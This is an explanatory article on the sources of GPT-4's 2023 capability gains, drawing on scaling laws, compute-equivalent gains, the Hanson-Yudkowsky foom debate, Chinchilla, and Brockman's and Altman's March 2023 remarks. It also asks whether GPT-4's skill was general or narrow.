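# GPT-4 in 2023: did its gains come from many improvements or single tricks, and was its ability general?

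## What GPT-4 is, and two questions about its progress

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text, including answers to questions, essays, translations and working computer programs. It scored so much higher on exams than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, that people began to debate two questions about its progress. The first was whether the gains came from hundreds of small improvements, from a few large ideas, or mostly from more computing power and data. The second was whether the model now had a general skill at solving problems or a large stock of narrow techniques that happened to cover the tests. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, though they are easy to confuse.

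OpenAI has since retired GPT-4. Its *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the date for removing several GPT-4 versions from its API, the service that lets outside programs use its models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed the shutdown. The evidence about what GPT-4 could do therefore comes mostly from research done while researchers still had access to it.

### How OpenAI made GPT-4

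A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer goes through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable.

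According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 is a Transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each position in a text can draw on information from the positions before it. In pretraining, its first and largest training stage, it learned to predict the next token in public data, such as internet text, and in data that OpenAI had licensed. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that this data included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and self-contradictory statements. A model that continues such text well may still respond to a question with another question or a plausible mistake, because documents on the internet contain plenty of both.

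Developers deal with this in post-training, which is later training that shapes the pretrained model's behaviour. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, outline the method as it stood in 2022. The developer first trains the model on examples of good responses written by people. It then trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. OpenAI reported that this stage steers GPT-4 but does not improve its exam results, which seemed to come mainly from pretraining.

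OpenAI disclosed very little else. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the dataset's make-up and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Outsiders had to estimate, and Davidson and colleagues used a common figure of about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for GPT-4, ten times the figure for GPT-3.5, and a computing cost of around $50 million.

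### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations compute and measure it in FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Pretraining reduces the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This error is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text.

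Loss falls with compute along a remarkably regular curve. A scaling law is a fitted curve of this kind, and OpenAI used the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. The exponent b is negative, so the term aC^b shrinks as compute grows, and b sets how fast. The coefficient a scales that term. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is never fully predictable. OpenAI took this form from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which calls c the irreducible loss and aC^b the reducible loss.

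Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the curve to Chinchilla, a family of models that the laboratory DeepMind trained for a 2022 study. They fixed b in advance at −1/6, the value their theory predicts, and the fit gave a = 1710 and c = 1.76. With 10^19 FLOP, the reducible part is 1710 divided by the sixth root of 10^19, or about 1.17, and the loss is 2.93. Multiplying the compute by 64 halves the reducible part to 0.58, because the sixth root of 64 is 2, and the loss falls to 2.34. The typical probability of the correct token rises from about one in nineteen to one in ten. Progress along the curve is steady, but each further halving of the reducible part takes 64 times as much compute as the last.

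The constants are less reliable than the curve. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, fitted the same form to models trained on a different collection of text and got b = −0.0737 and c = 0.51. With those values, halving the reducible loss would take roughly 12,000 times the compute instead of 64 times. Much of the difference comes from how each fit divides the loss into reducible and irreducible parts, and Henighan and colleagues admitted that they could not meaningfully estimate the irreducible part for language, even from the largest language models of 2020. A curve can still forecast well when its constants are uncertain. Dey and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss in a similar way.

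A forecast of loss does not predict what a model can do, so developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. There was also an early reason to doubt that a falling loss brings general skill. Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on computer-generated maths problems, then tested them on harder problems than those in the training set. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on the familiar kind, so size itself did not improve what the paper calls "strong generalization".

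### Putting improvements on one scale

Researchers compare different improvements to a model by estimating how much extra compute would have had the same effect as each. This puts a change that adds ten points on a maths benchmark on the same scale as one that lowers the loss by 0.05. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses an early version of this idea. It compares the cost of training the models of 2018 with the cost of scaling up the methods of 2012 to the same performance by adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

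The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson and colleagues measure how well a model does when trained with compute C by the old method, and how well it does with the same C and the improvement. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the better result, and divide C′ by C. For example, if a model trained with the improvement and 10^22 FLOP matches an old-style model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 5.

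In one case, a language model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each school maths problem. A verifier, which was a copy of the model with extra training in judging solutions, then chose the best. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so using a verifier improved results more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute did.

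Each compute-equivalent gain is measured on a particular test. For the human-feedback recipe described above, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. A method can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain while improving only a very narrow range of abilities.

It can also hide how many changes went into it. If a better training method lowered a in the Chinchilla curve by 10 percent, the old method would need 1.88 times the compute to keep up, because b is −1/6. Ten such improvements, if they did not interfere with one another, would be worth about 560 times the compute. A single idea that lowered a by 65 percent would produce the same gain and the same curve, so the loss alone could not show which had happened.

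The same difficulty affects broad estimates of GPT-4's progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's "effective" training compute at 100,000 to one million times that of GPT-2, a model from about four years earlier, and nearer ten million times with post-training included. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The measure is useful for describing how far the models had come, but a study of causes has to separate the two factors it combines.

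To separate them, researchers run ablations: they remove one component, train the model again and measure what they lose. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to test whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones. They also treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, not a fixed number. An improvement that lowers a reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, while one that makes b more negative saves more in larger training runs and may look unimpressive in a small experiment. This second type is called a scale-dependent innovation. It makes the effect of a clever idea hard to separate from the effect of a bigger budget, because the idea brings large savings only in expensive training runs.

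### Causes and ability

The question of causes is whether developers got the gains from many small improvements, a few large ones, or scale. The question of ability is whether the model gained general problem-solving skill or many narrow techniques. The table pairs the possible answers and gives the evidence expected for each pair. Scale shares a row with the large improvements because using more compute is also a single identifiable change.

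| | General problem-solving skill | Many narrow techniques |
|---|---|---|
| **One or a few large changes, or scale** | Undoing one change removes most of the gain, and scores drop on nearly every kind of task. With the change in place, the model also improves on new problems that resemble nothing in its training data. | Undoing one change removes most of the gain, but only on certain kinds of task. Scores fall back when testers alter familiar problems. |
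| **Many small improvements** | Undoing any one change costs little, and undoing all of them costs a great deal. Scores on unrelated tests rise together, and the gains carry over to new problems. | Each change lifts its own group of tasks and leaves the rest alone. Scores are uneven, and the model fails on new kinds of problem that no change was aimed at. |

Each of these combinations is plausible. Adding pretraining compute is a very simple change, and Davidson and colleagues observe that its benefits tend to be general, whereas those of later additions are often specific to one domain. The maths verifier was also a single, powerful change, but it was built to judge solutions to maths problems. Six additions to DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode together raised the share of contest problems solved by a one-billion-parameter version from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. All six served competitive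 programming and seem unlikely to help with a history exam. By contrast, the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different activation functions and better ways of encoding a token's position, lower the loss on text in general.

Both questions allow answers in between. Half of a model's gain might come from one idea and the rest from fifty others, and a skill might apply throughout mathematics but not outside it.

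Outsiders could also study GPT-4's ability more easily than the causes of its gains. Anyone with access could write a new problem and see how the model answered. But an ablation requires the training recipe, which OpenAI did not release, so outsiders could study the causes only indirectly, through other models and the history of the field.

### Why the answers matter

If progress is the sum of hundreds of small improvements, no single success or failure changes the total much, and extending the past trend is a reasonable way to forecast. If it comes from a few large ideas, progress is more uneven, and the last advance is little help in predicting when the next will come. If it comes mostly from scale, forecasters should watch budgets, chips and electricity. OpenAI had a practical stake in forecasting because, it wrote, having some sense of a model's capabilities before training could improve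 decisions about safety and deployment.

What causes progress also affects whether one laboratory can leap ahead of the others. A single powerful idea could give its discoverer a sudden lead, but that lead could vanish quickly because one idea is easy to leak or rediscover. As the research group Epoch AI noted in a 2026 newsletter, a rival catches up soon after a breakthrough when innovations are easy to replicate. If progress comes from hundreds of small improvements, the race is slower, and the accumulated know-how is hard to copy all at once. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale-dependent improvements favour whoever already has the most compute.

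How far to trust GPT-4's test scores depends on whether its ability is general. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Such a score is decent evidence that a person can handle an unfamiliar legal problem, because people who pass the exam usually have the underlying skill. The same inference holds for GPT-4 if its skill was general. If it had instead learned techniques for the kinds of question that bar exams contain, the score predicts little beyond its results on similar questions, and a law firm relying on it would find gaps in the model's ability when using it on real cases. Developers can widen such gaps by tuning their models to popular benchmarks. The Epoch AI newsletter guessed that this called for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models do generalize to some extent, but could not say how much.

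## A few insights or many: the argument from 2008 to 2022

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. Much of their disagreement was about how many new ideas AI still needed. The number mattered because a small team might find a few powerful ideas and keep them secret, whereas thousands of small ones would come from many people and leak between groups.

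### Ten insights or thousands

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve (p. 142). He thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights (p. 406). In the 2011 debate he guessed that building an AI would take "about ten" more insights, and probably fewer than a hundred (p. 445). In answer to a separate question that evening, he said that "one or two" such insights would let an AI in somebody's basement outcompete the world (p. 450).

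His main evidence was biological. Evolution works slowly and crudely, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of which he took to be junk, so the instructions for building a brain have to be fairly short (pp. 443–444). Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have almost the same brain areas, and the two lines split only five million years ago. He thought this left too little time for much new machinery to evolve, yet only humans do science (pp. 447–448). The figure of ten had a looser basis. He took one insight he considered settled, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality, and asked how many more of that size seemed necessary to fill the gaps in cognitive science. He admitted this was largely intuition (pp. 444–445).

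He gave hardware a much smaller role. He thought a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one (pp. 256–257). He also listed ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was planning to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it (p. 346).

Hanson reasoned from ordinary technology. Most tools, he wrote, need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users (p. 10). He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had most of the key ideas decades early, but his tools never made his own team radically productive. Hanson accepted that some insights have a very wide scope, but he thought they were rare and far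 outnumbered by narrow ones (p. 144).

Hanson used the word "content" for everything a mind has accumulated, including facts, routines and strategies. He argued that a new city in the desert with a better street plan would draw few people away from New York, because New York's value lies in its people and the many specific things they do there (p. 446). He thought minds similarly depend more on their content than on their architecture. Hanson, who had worked in AI for nine years, reported that older researchers kept seeing old architectures return under new names (p. 473). Eurisko, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules, improved for a while and then stalled, and its creator, Douglas Lenat, concluded that it knew too little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, which Hanson admired and Yudkowsky thought hopeless (pp. 226–229). Hanson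 also held that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power (p. 497).

He also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Language let humans accumulate culture, and culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it, so a large gap in results does not require a large gap in design (p. 495). He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world (p. 355). Ten such insights would multiply it by only about a thousand. But these results depend on how much each insight is worth, and neither man had a measure like compute-equivalent gain to settle that.

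Neither side's evidence was very direct. A short genome limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but people spend some twenty years learning, so the genome's length is weak evidence of how much content a capable adult needs. Hanson extrapolated from cities, factories and software, none of which learn much by themselves.

Their views still imply different histories of AI. If Yudkowsky was right, theoretical breakthroughs should have brought progress in jumps, on fairly modest hardware, and produced systems that could learn many different things. Hanson's account implies that laboratories would copy one another and improve gradually, and that the best systems would be those with the most content and computing power. The two also leaned different ways on whether ability is general. Yudkowsky told a parable about creatures that evolved the ability to add five to a number, then to add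 six to odd numbers, and so on, until these special cases covered nearly every sum they met and general addition no longer gave them an advantage (p. 142). He thought human insight did better than that. Hanson said a human head contained millions of algorithms, which computers were slowly acquiring (p. 453).

### The Transformer

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step has to wait for the previous one, and details from early in a long passage tend to fade. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced that year, instead looks back at the text directly through an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. In the version that GPT models use, it scores the current token and each earlier one by multiplying the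 current query with that token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the length of each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so two tokens with scaled scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This lets the token "it" in "Maria put the cake in the oven and checked it" take most of its information from "cake". The network repeats the operation through many layers, each of which also contains a small network. During training, the network can process every position in a text at once, which suits graphics chips and makes very large training runs practical.

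This looks like the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, since one compact design replaced recurrent networks in language and then spread to images and speech. But it also fits what Hanson's older colleagues used to say. Translation systems had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and the Google team took other important parts from papers of the previous two years. The team then removed the recurrence and showed that the rest worked better without it. This could be one large insight or the last of a series of small ones, depending on how far back one starts counting. Hanson was clearly right about leaks, though, since Google published the design and OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it by 2018.

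### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

A third position was that computing power deserved most of the credit. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, and on a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a chess program is to build in more knowledge of chess. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and after a few years a simpler program that searches far more positions overtakes the one with more built-in knowledge. This happened in chess in 1997, when a program based on massive search defeated world champion Garry Kasparov, and in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the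 vocal tract.

Sutton agreed with Hanson about hardware and about how endlessly complex the contents of minds are. He advised building in only general methods of search and learning and letting the machine find the complexity itself, which is a direct argument against projects like Cyc. His argument still leaves some room for insights, because the winning systems in his examples relied on ideas such as self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. His history shows that computation with a few general ideas beat hand-built knowledge, but it can't show how far the computation would have got without those ideas.

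OpenAI's next two models came close to testing this. GPT-2, from 2019, was a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token of web pages. It could attempt a rough summary of an article if a user added "TL;DR" to the end, although nobody had trained it to summarise. GPT-3, from 2020, had nearly the same design and was 117 times larger. Users could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern for a fourth with no change to its parameters. Early that year, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan had found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased, while the depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. Scale therefore seemed to matter most.

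Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, drew the strongest conclusion from these results, that intelligence comes from simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, given varied enough experience at a large enough scale. Branwen's explanation is that a large network contains many possible smaller models of its data, and those that memorise or use superficial cues are the quickest to learn. A table of memorised sums, for example, is at first simpler than a procedure for addition. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, so with enough data the procedure becomes the simpler way to predict the text, and training favours it. If this is right, the increase in scale accounts for most of the gains and also produces general skill. Branwen had expected the returns to scale to shrink at around 100 billion parameters, and counted the fact that they did not as evidence for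 the hypothesis.

GPT-3's arithmetic only partly supports the mechanism. In OpenAI's tests it got every two-digit addition right, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and only about a quarter of four-digit ones. It is unlikely to have memorised the three-digit sums, since there are hundreds of thousands of them, but someone who knows how to add would not fail three times out of four because of one more digit. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that further scaling would make models better at sounding as if they reasoned abstractly, and that this improvement would lead to little. Later models proved that forecast wrong, though by then developers had changed more than scale.

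### Why both sides could claim GPT-3

Yudkowsky could reasonably cite GPT-3 as support for his side. Its architecture is one block repeated 96 times, and its pretraining had one objective. It could translate and solve anagrams without a separate part for either. He had also imagined an AI that would absorb existing human knowledge very quickly from the internet (pp. 453–454), and GPT-3 used nothing like Cyc's hand-written facts. He later said that GPT-3 was simpler and generalised more than even he had argued against Hanson. However, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, found no clear prediction of this kind in the text.

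A supporter of Hanson would point to the enormous amount of content that went into the model, since people had written nearly all of its 300 billion tokens of training text. A desktop computer doing 50 billion operations a second, a fair figure for 2008, would have needed about 200,000 years to train it. Yudkowsky could reply that he was talking about running a well-designed mind, not training a badly designed one, but by 2022 nobody had built anything that supported this claim. OpenAI's approach was close to the supercomputer full of neural networks that he had listed as a way of avoiding the problem.

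Yudkowsky had better evidence in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned superhuman Go in 2017 without seeing any human games, so it didn't need the skill people had accumulated over centuries. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts Hanson's reply that this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. The reply seems fair, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let a program generate its own practice, but nothing similar existed for learning what people know about medicine or French.

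GPT-3 could support both Yudkowsky and Hanson because they were counting different things. Yudkowsky counted the ideas needed to write the program, and there were few of them. Hanson was more interested in the vast amount that has to go into a mind before it is useful. The scaling hypothesis fits both facts better than either man's position in the debate does.

### Chinchilla

Scaling turned out to be less simple than it looked in 2020. Kaplan's team had concluded from its curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories built ever larger models on roughly the amount of text GPT-3 had used. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models, varying their size and the amount of text, and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.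 This meant about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had used fewer than two. DeepMind tested the finding by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks at a quarter of the size. By the same rule, OpenAI would have made better use of GPT-3's compute by training a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

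The earlier advice was wrong because of details. DeepMind partly blamed how Kaplan's team had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Later researchers pointed to other details, such as which parameters the team had counted. Hanson expected progress to consist of small corrections like these, although the resulting rule was a single change with a large effect. Following it required no new architecture but much more text, which any laboratory had to find after 2022 if it wanted to make good use of a bigger computer.

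## March to June 2023: the demonstrations and OpenAI's account of the gains

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The same day Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, demonstrated the model in a live video for developers. CodePen, a website for trying out web code, quoted a count of 1.5 million views in 20 hours, so for many people the video was the first evidence about the new model. Brockman gave GPT-4 four main tasks. *[Chat GPT] GPT-4 Developer Livestream 번역* (2023) contains a transcript of his commentary with a Korean translation.

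### Four tasks on a livestream

Brockman said that the staff all had favourite tasks they kept trying on the model during training. He opened with the first one that GPT-4 could do and GPT-3.5 never really managed, which was to summarise an article in one sentence whose words all begin with the same letter. He pasted in the top of that day's announcement and asked for words beginning with G. GPT-3.5 did not follow the rule. GPT-4, given the same prompt, followed it except for the word "AI", which Brockman did not allow. He then tried A, allowing "GPT-4" as an exception, and Q, which viewers had suggested. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*, reported a grammatical sentence for each letter.

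This was the best controlled of the four tasks, because it was the only one that Brockman also gave to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also can't have copied its answers, because the announcement was too new for anyone to have summarised it in words beginning with Q. But Brockman chose this task from an unknown number of favourites because it worked, and three letters are a very small sample. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time would get all three right about a third of the time.

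The skill may also be quite narrow, since sentences of this kind are an old word game with plenty of examples online. Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that counting characters and words is hard for these models because of the way they are built (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). A person who can write a sentence in Q-words can also count its letters, but GPT-4's ability to write one did not guarantee that it could count them.

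Brockman also asked GPT-4 what the announcement had in common with an article about a tool for building web apps. It answered that both made technology more accessible. When he said this was not insightful enough, it answered that both bridged the gap between powerful technology and practical applications, a description that would fit almost any two articles about software.

For the second task, GPT-4 had to write a bot for the chat service Discord that would pass users' messages and pictures to GPT-4 and post the replies. Brockman told it to outline the program and then write the code. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so he pasted in instructions for OpenAI's newer chat interface and a short note of his own about images. The first version crashed because it lacked a setting that Discord had introduced in 2020. He pasted in the error message without comment, and GPT-4 corrected the code.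 The next version clashed with Jupyter, the programming environment he was using, and GPT-4 fixed that once he told it about Jupyter.

The bot now ran and described a screenshot in detail, but some messages reached it blank. Since September 2022, Discord had required bots to have a special permission to read messages that didn't mention them by name. Brockman pasted in Discord's entire documentation page, which he estimated at 10,000 to 15,000 words, and asked GPT-4 what was wrong. It identified the missing permission.

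That last repair is probably the best evidence in the broadcast that GPT-4 could do more than repeat what it had learned. Discord made the change after the training data ended, and GPT-4 connected a symptom to a rule in the middle of a long, badly formatted text. The repair is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could build software by itself. Brockman noticed each fault, knew what information would help and supplied it. He had also prepared the blank messages, since he called them "a dirty trick that we played on the AI". Discord bots are a popular beginner's project, and programmers had published fixes for the first two errors long before. Brockman said that GPT-3.5 would "totally choke" on the request, but he didn't try it.

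Next Brockman photographed a notebook page on which he had sketched a joke website, and sent the picture to the bot. GPT-4 returned code for a working page and made up the jokes. So it could read handwriting and a rough layout and turn both into a program, which GPT-3.5 could not attempt because it accepted only text. The page was very simple, though, and web tutorials contain thousands like it. In the CodePen post, GPT-4 also produced a working page on request, with a button that opens a random Wikipedia article. Reading the sketch was the more novel half of Brockman's task, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check it, because the company had so far shared image input with only one partner, an app for blind people called Be My Eyes.

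The software developer Willison said in *GPT-4 Developer Livestream* that the last task really struck him. Brockman pasted in about 16 pages of the American tax code and described a married couple, Alice and Bob, and their incomes. He asked for their 2018 standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income before tax. While GPT-4 worked, he went through the law by hand. A couple filing jointly gets 200 percent of an amount that the code sets at $3,000, but a special rule for 2018 to 2025 replaces the $3,000 with $12,000. The answer is therefore $24,000, which GPT-4 gave with an explanation.

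The match is weaker evidence than it seemed, because GPT-4 could have known the figure without reading the statute. Ordinary couples filing jointly for 2018 all had a standard deduction of $24,000, and tax guides had printed that number many times before GPT-4's training data ended. The explanation is better evidence, but Brockman did not check it independently. He admitted that he had once spent half an hour failing to understand the passage, and that he understood it only by following GPT-4's reasoning. He then asked for the couple's total tax, which GPT-4 worked out without a calculator, and he did not check the total. He said its mental arithmetic was amazing "every time it does it", so he had evidently run the example before.

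Tax Notes' *Off the Beaten Tax* (2023) collected reactions. A writer for the financial site ForexLive thought GPT-4 was on the path to putting millions of accountants out of work. The tax lawyer Justin Hughes looked forward to the first court case in which somebody defends a mistake by saying they relied on ChatGPT. An accountant has to be right on nearly every return, but Brockman gave no failure rate for this task or any other.

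In his interview, Altman explained why the answers that get attention may not be typical. If someone asks a model the same question 10,000 times and ranks the answers from best to worst, he said, most users see something like answer 5,000, but answer 10,000 gets the attention on Twitter. A company that rehearses its own demonstration is instead choosing from the best answers.

Brockman concluded that one system had handled code, language and tax, although OpenAI had not trained it to be a tax adviser. The range is impressive and counts against the idea that GPT-4 had only a few tricks. But a model with thousands of narrow techniques could also have managed all four tasks, because the internet is full of word games, chat bots, simple web pages and tax advice. An invented tax code with unfamiliar rules and amounts would have been a much better test.

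Microsoft researchers made a far bolder claim the same month, in a paper whose title credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on any kind of intellectual task. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?*, they had used an early, unrestricted version for six months while working to add it to the search engine Bing. They reported that it solved new and difficult problems in mathematics, medicine, law and other fields at close to human level without special prompting. In one test it used calendar and email tools to arrange a dinner for an evening when all the guests were free. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI, but conceded that it made things up, struggled with some mathematics and did not think in a humanlike way. AIwire pointed out that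 Microsoft stood to benefit from the claim because it had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. More fundamentally, the researchers had not tested the version OpenAI released, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments. Their definition of intelligence also included learning from experience, but GPT-4's parameters did not change as people used it. Altman had at least as much to gain from the claim, but he told Fridman that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

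### Altman's account of the gains

Brockman said little about where the improvement had come from. He said OpenAI had spent two years on GPT-4, beginning by rebuilding all of its training software, and he recalled pagers going off at two in the morning when the model needed fixing. This suggests that the gains came from a lot of engineering. But while he waited for the joke website, he also marvelled that a network which had only practised predicting what comes next had picked up all these skills, which suggests a single simple idea.

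Altman was more definite when Fridman asked him whether the step from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 involved technical leaps or was mostly a matter of alignment, or getting the model to behave as people want. He said there were many technical leaps in the base model, which is the model before post-training. OpenAI was good at finding small wins and multiplying them together, he said, and their "multiplicative impact" produced the big leaps. He described the work as "hundreds of complicated things", though outsiders might think the company had "probably" done one thing. He mentioned how OpenAI collected and cleaned its data, how it ran the training, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the architecture.

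Small improvements can produce very large gains when they multiply. If each of 200 improvements is equivalent to 2 percent more compute, together they are equivalent to 52 times the compute, compared with 5 times if they only added up. But the total depends heavily on the size of each improvement, and at half a percent each, 200 improvements multiply to a factor of only 2.7. Altman gave no figures, so his statement is consistent with small improvements contributing either a huge amount or a modest one.

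Altman was in a good position to know, but he also had a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI had just declined to publish its methods, and a rival who hears that there are hundreds of secrets, each "pretty big" in some sense, may decide that copying them is hopeless. Investors would like the same answer, because no single leak could give away OpenAI's advantage. But a brilliant breakthrough would have been equally good publicity, and Altman didn't claim one. He probably described the work more or less as he saw it.

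It is harder to tell what Altman was counting, because in one short answer he spoke of both technical leaps and small wins. Earlier in the interview he had said that at every stage of making GPT-4 OpenAI had to come up with new ideas or "just execute existing ideas really well". Some of the hundreds of things were therefore good execution of existing ideas, and he didn't say how many. He also told Fridman that if he had to pick one moment in the history of these models, it would be ChatGPT, because human feedback and the chat interface had made the model usable. He thought the feedback worked remarkably well with very little data. Human feedback is a fair example of a single method with a large effect, though it affected the model's usefulness and not what the base model could do.

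Altman did not include compute in his list. By the usual estimates, OpenAI used more than 60 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Fridman next asked whether size mattered. Altman compared the interest in parameter counts to the race for more gigahertz in the processors of the 1990s and 2000s, and said that performance is what matters. He gave no figure for GPT-4's parameters or compute.

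OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the extra compute mattered a great deal. The company had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. Such forecasts work only if the small models are built and trained in mostly the same way as the large one. The small models must therefore already have had many of the improvements Altman was talking about, yet they performed far worse than GPT-4. Those improvements could have helped OpenAI get more performance from the same compute than it had with GPT-3, but it still needed an enormous training run to reach GPT-4's level.

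Altman thought large language models were part of the way to AGI, but that other "super important things" were still missing and nobody yet knew what they were. He said he could believe an oracle who told him that a distant successor, a GPT-10, had become an AGI with only very small new ideas, but he would have expected to need "a new big idea". The next day he told the journalist Kara Swisher that he worried less about companies copying OpenAI's approach than about somebody with a very different idea. His account of the previous three years therefore resembled Hanson's view, though his expectations for the future were closer to Yudkowsky's.

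Outsiders looked for a single trick behind GPT-4, much as Altman had said they would. *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, passed on a rumour that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Such a network contains several sub-networks, and a small routing calculation chooses which of them to use for each token. The developer can then add parameters without running all of them at every step. The article warned that the people behind the rumour did not work at OpenAI, and added that the technique was neither new nor OpenAI's invention.

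Even if the rumour was true, it would not settle what caused GPT-4's gains. In January 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, had argued that ordinary Transformers, which use every parameter for every token, were approaching a practical limit, and that GPT-4 would get past it. SemiAnalysis' later *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure* played down the cost of training, arguing that even hundreds of millions of dollars was trivial for the companies involved. On this account the mixture of experts was a single trick whose main benefit was to make more scale practical. It is hard to say how much of the resulting gain came from the trick and how much from the scale.

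### The dispute on LessWrong

In June 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* used Altman's words as evidence in the old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The post, published on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, went through the predictions in their debate one by one. It put the question of whether progress comes from few insights or many in a section for predictions that are harder to call. It compared Hanson's view with the history of aircraft, in which hundreds of refinements added up and there was no moment when planes suddenly became useful.

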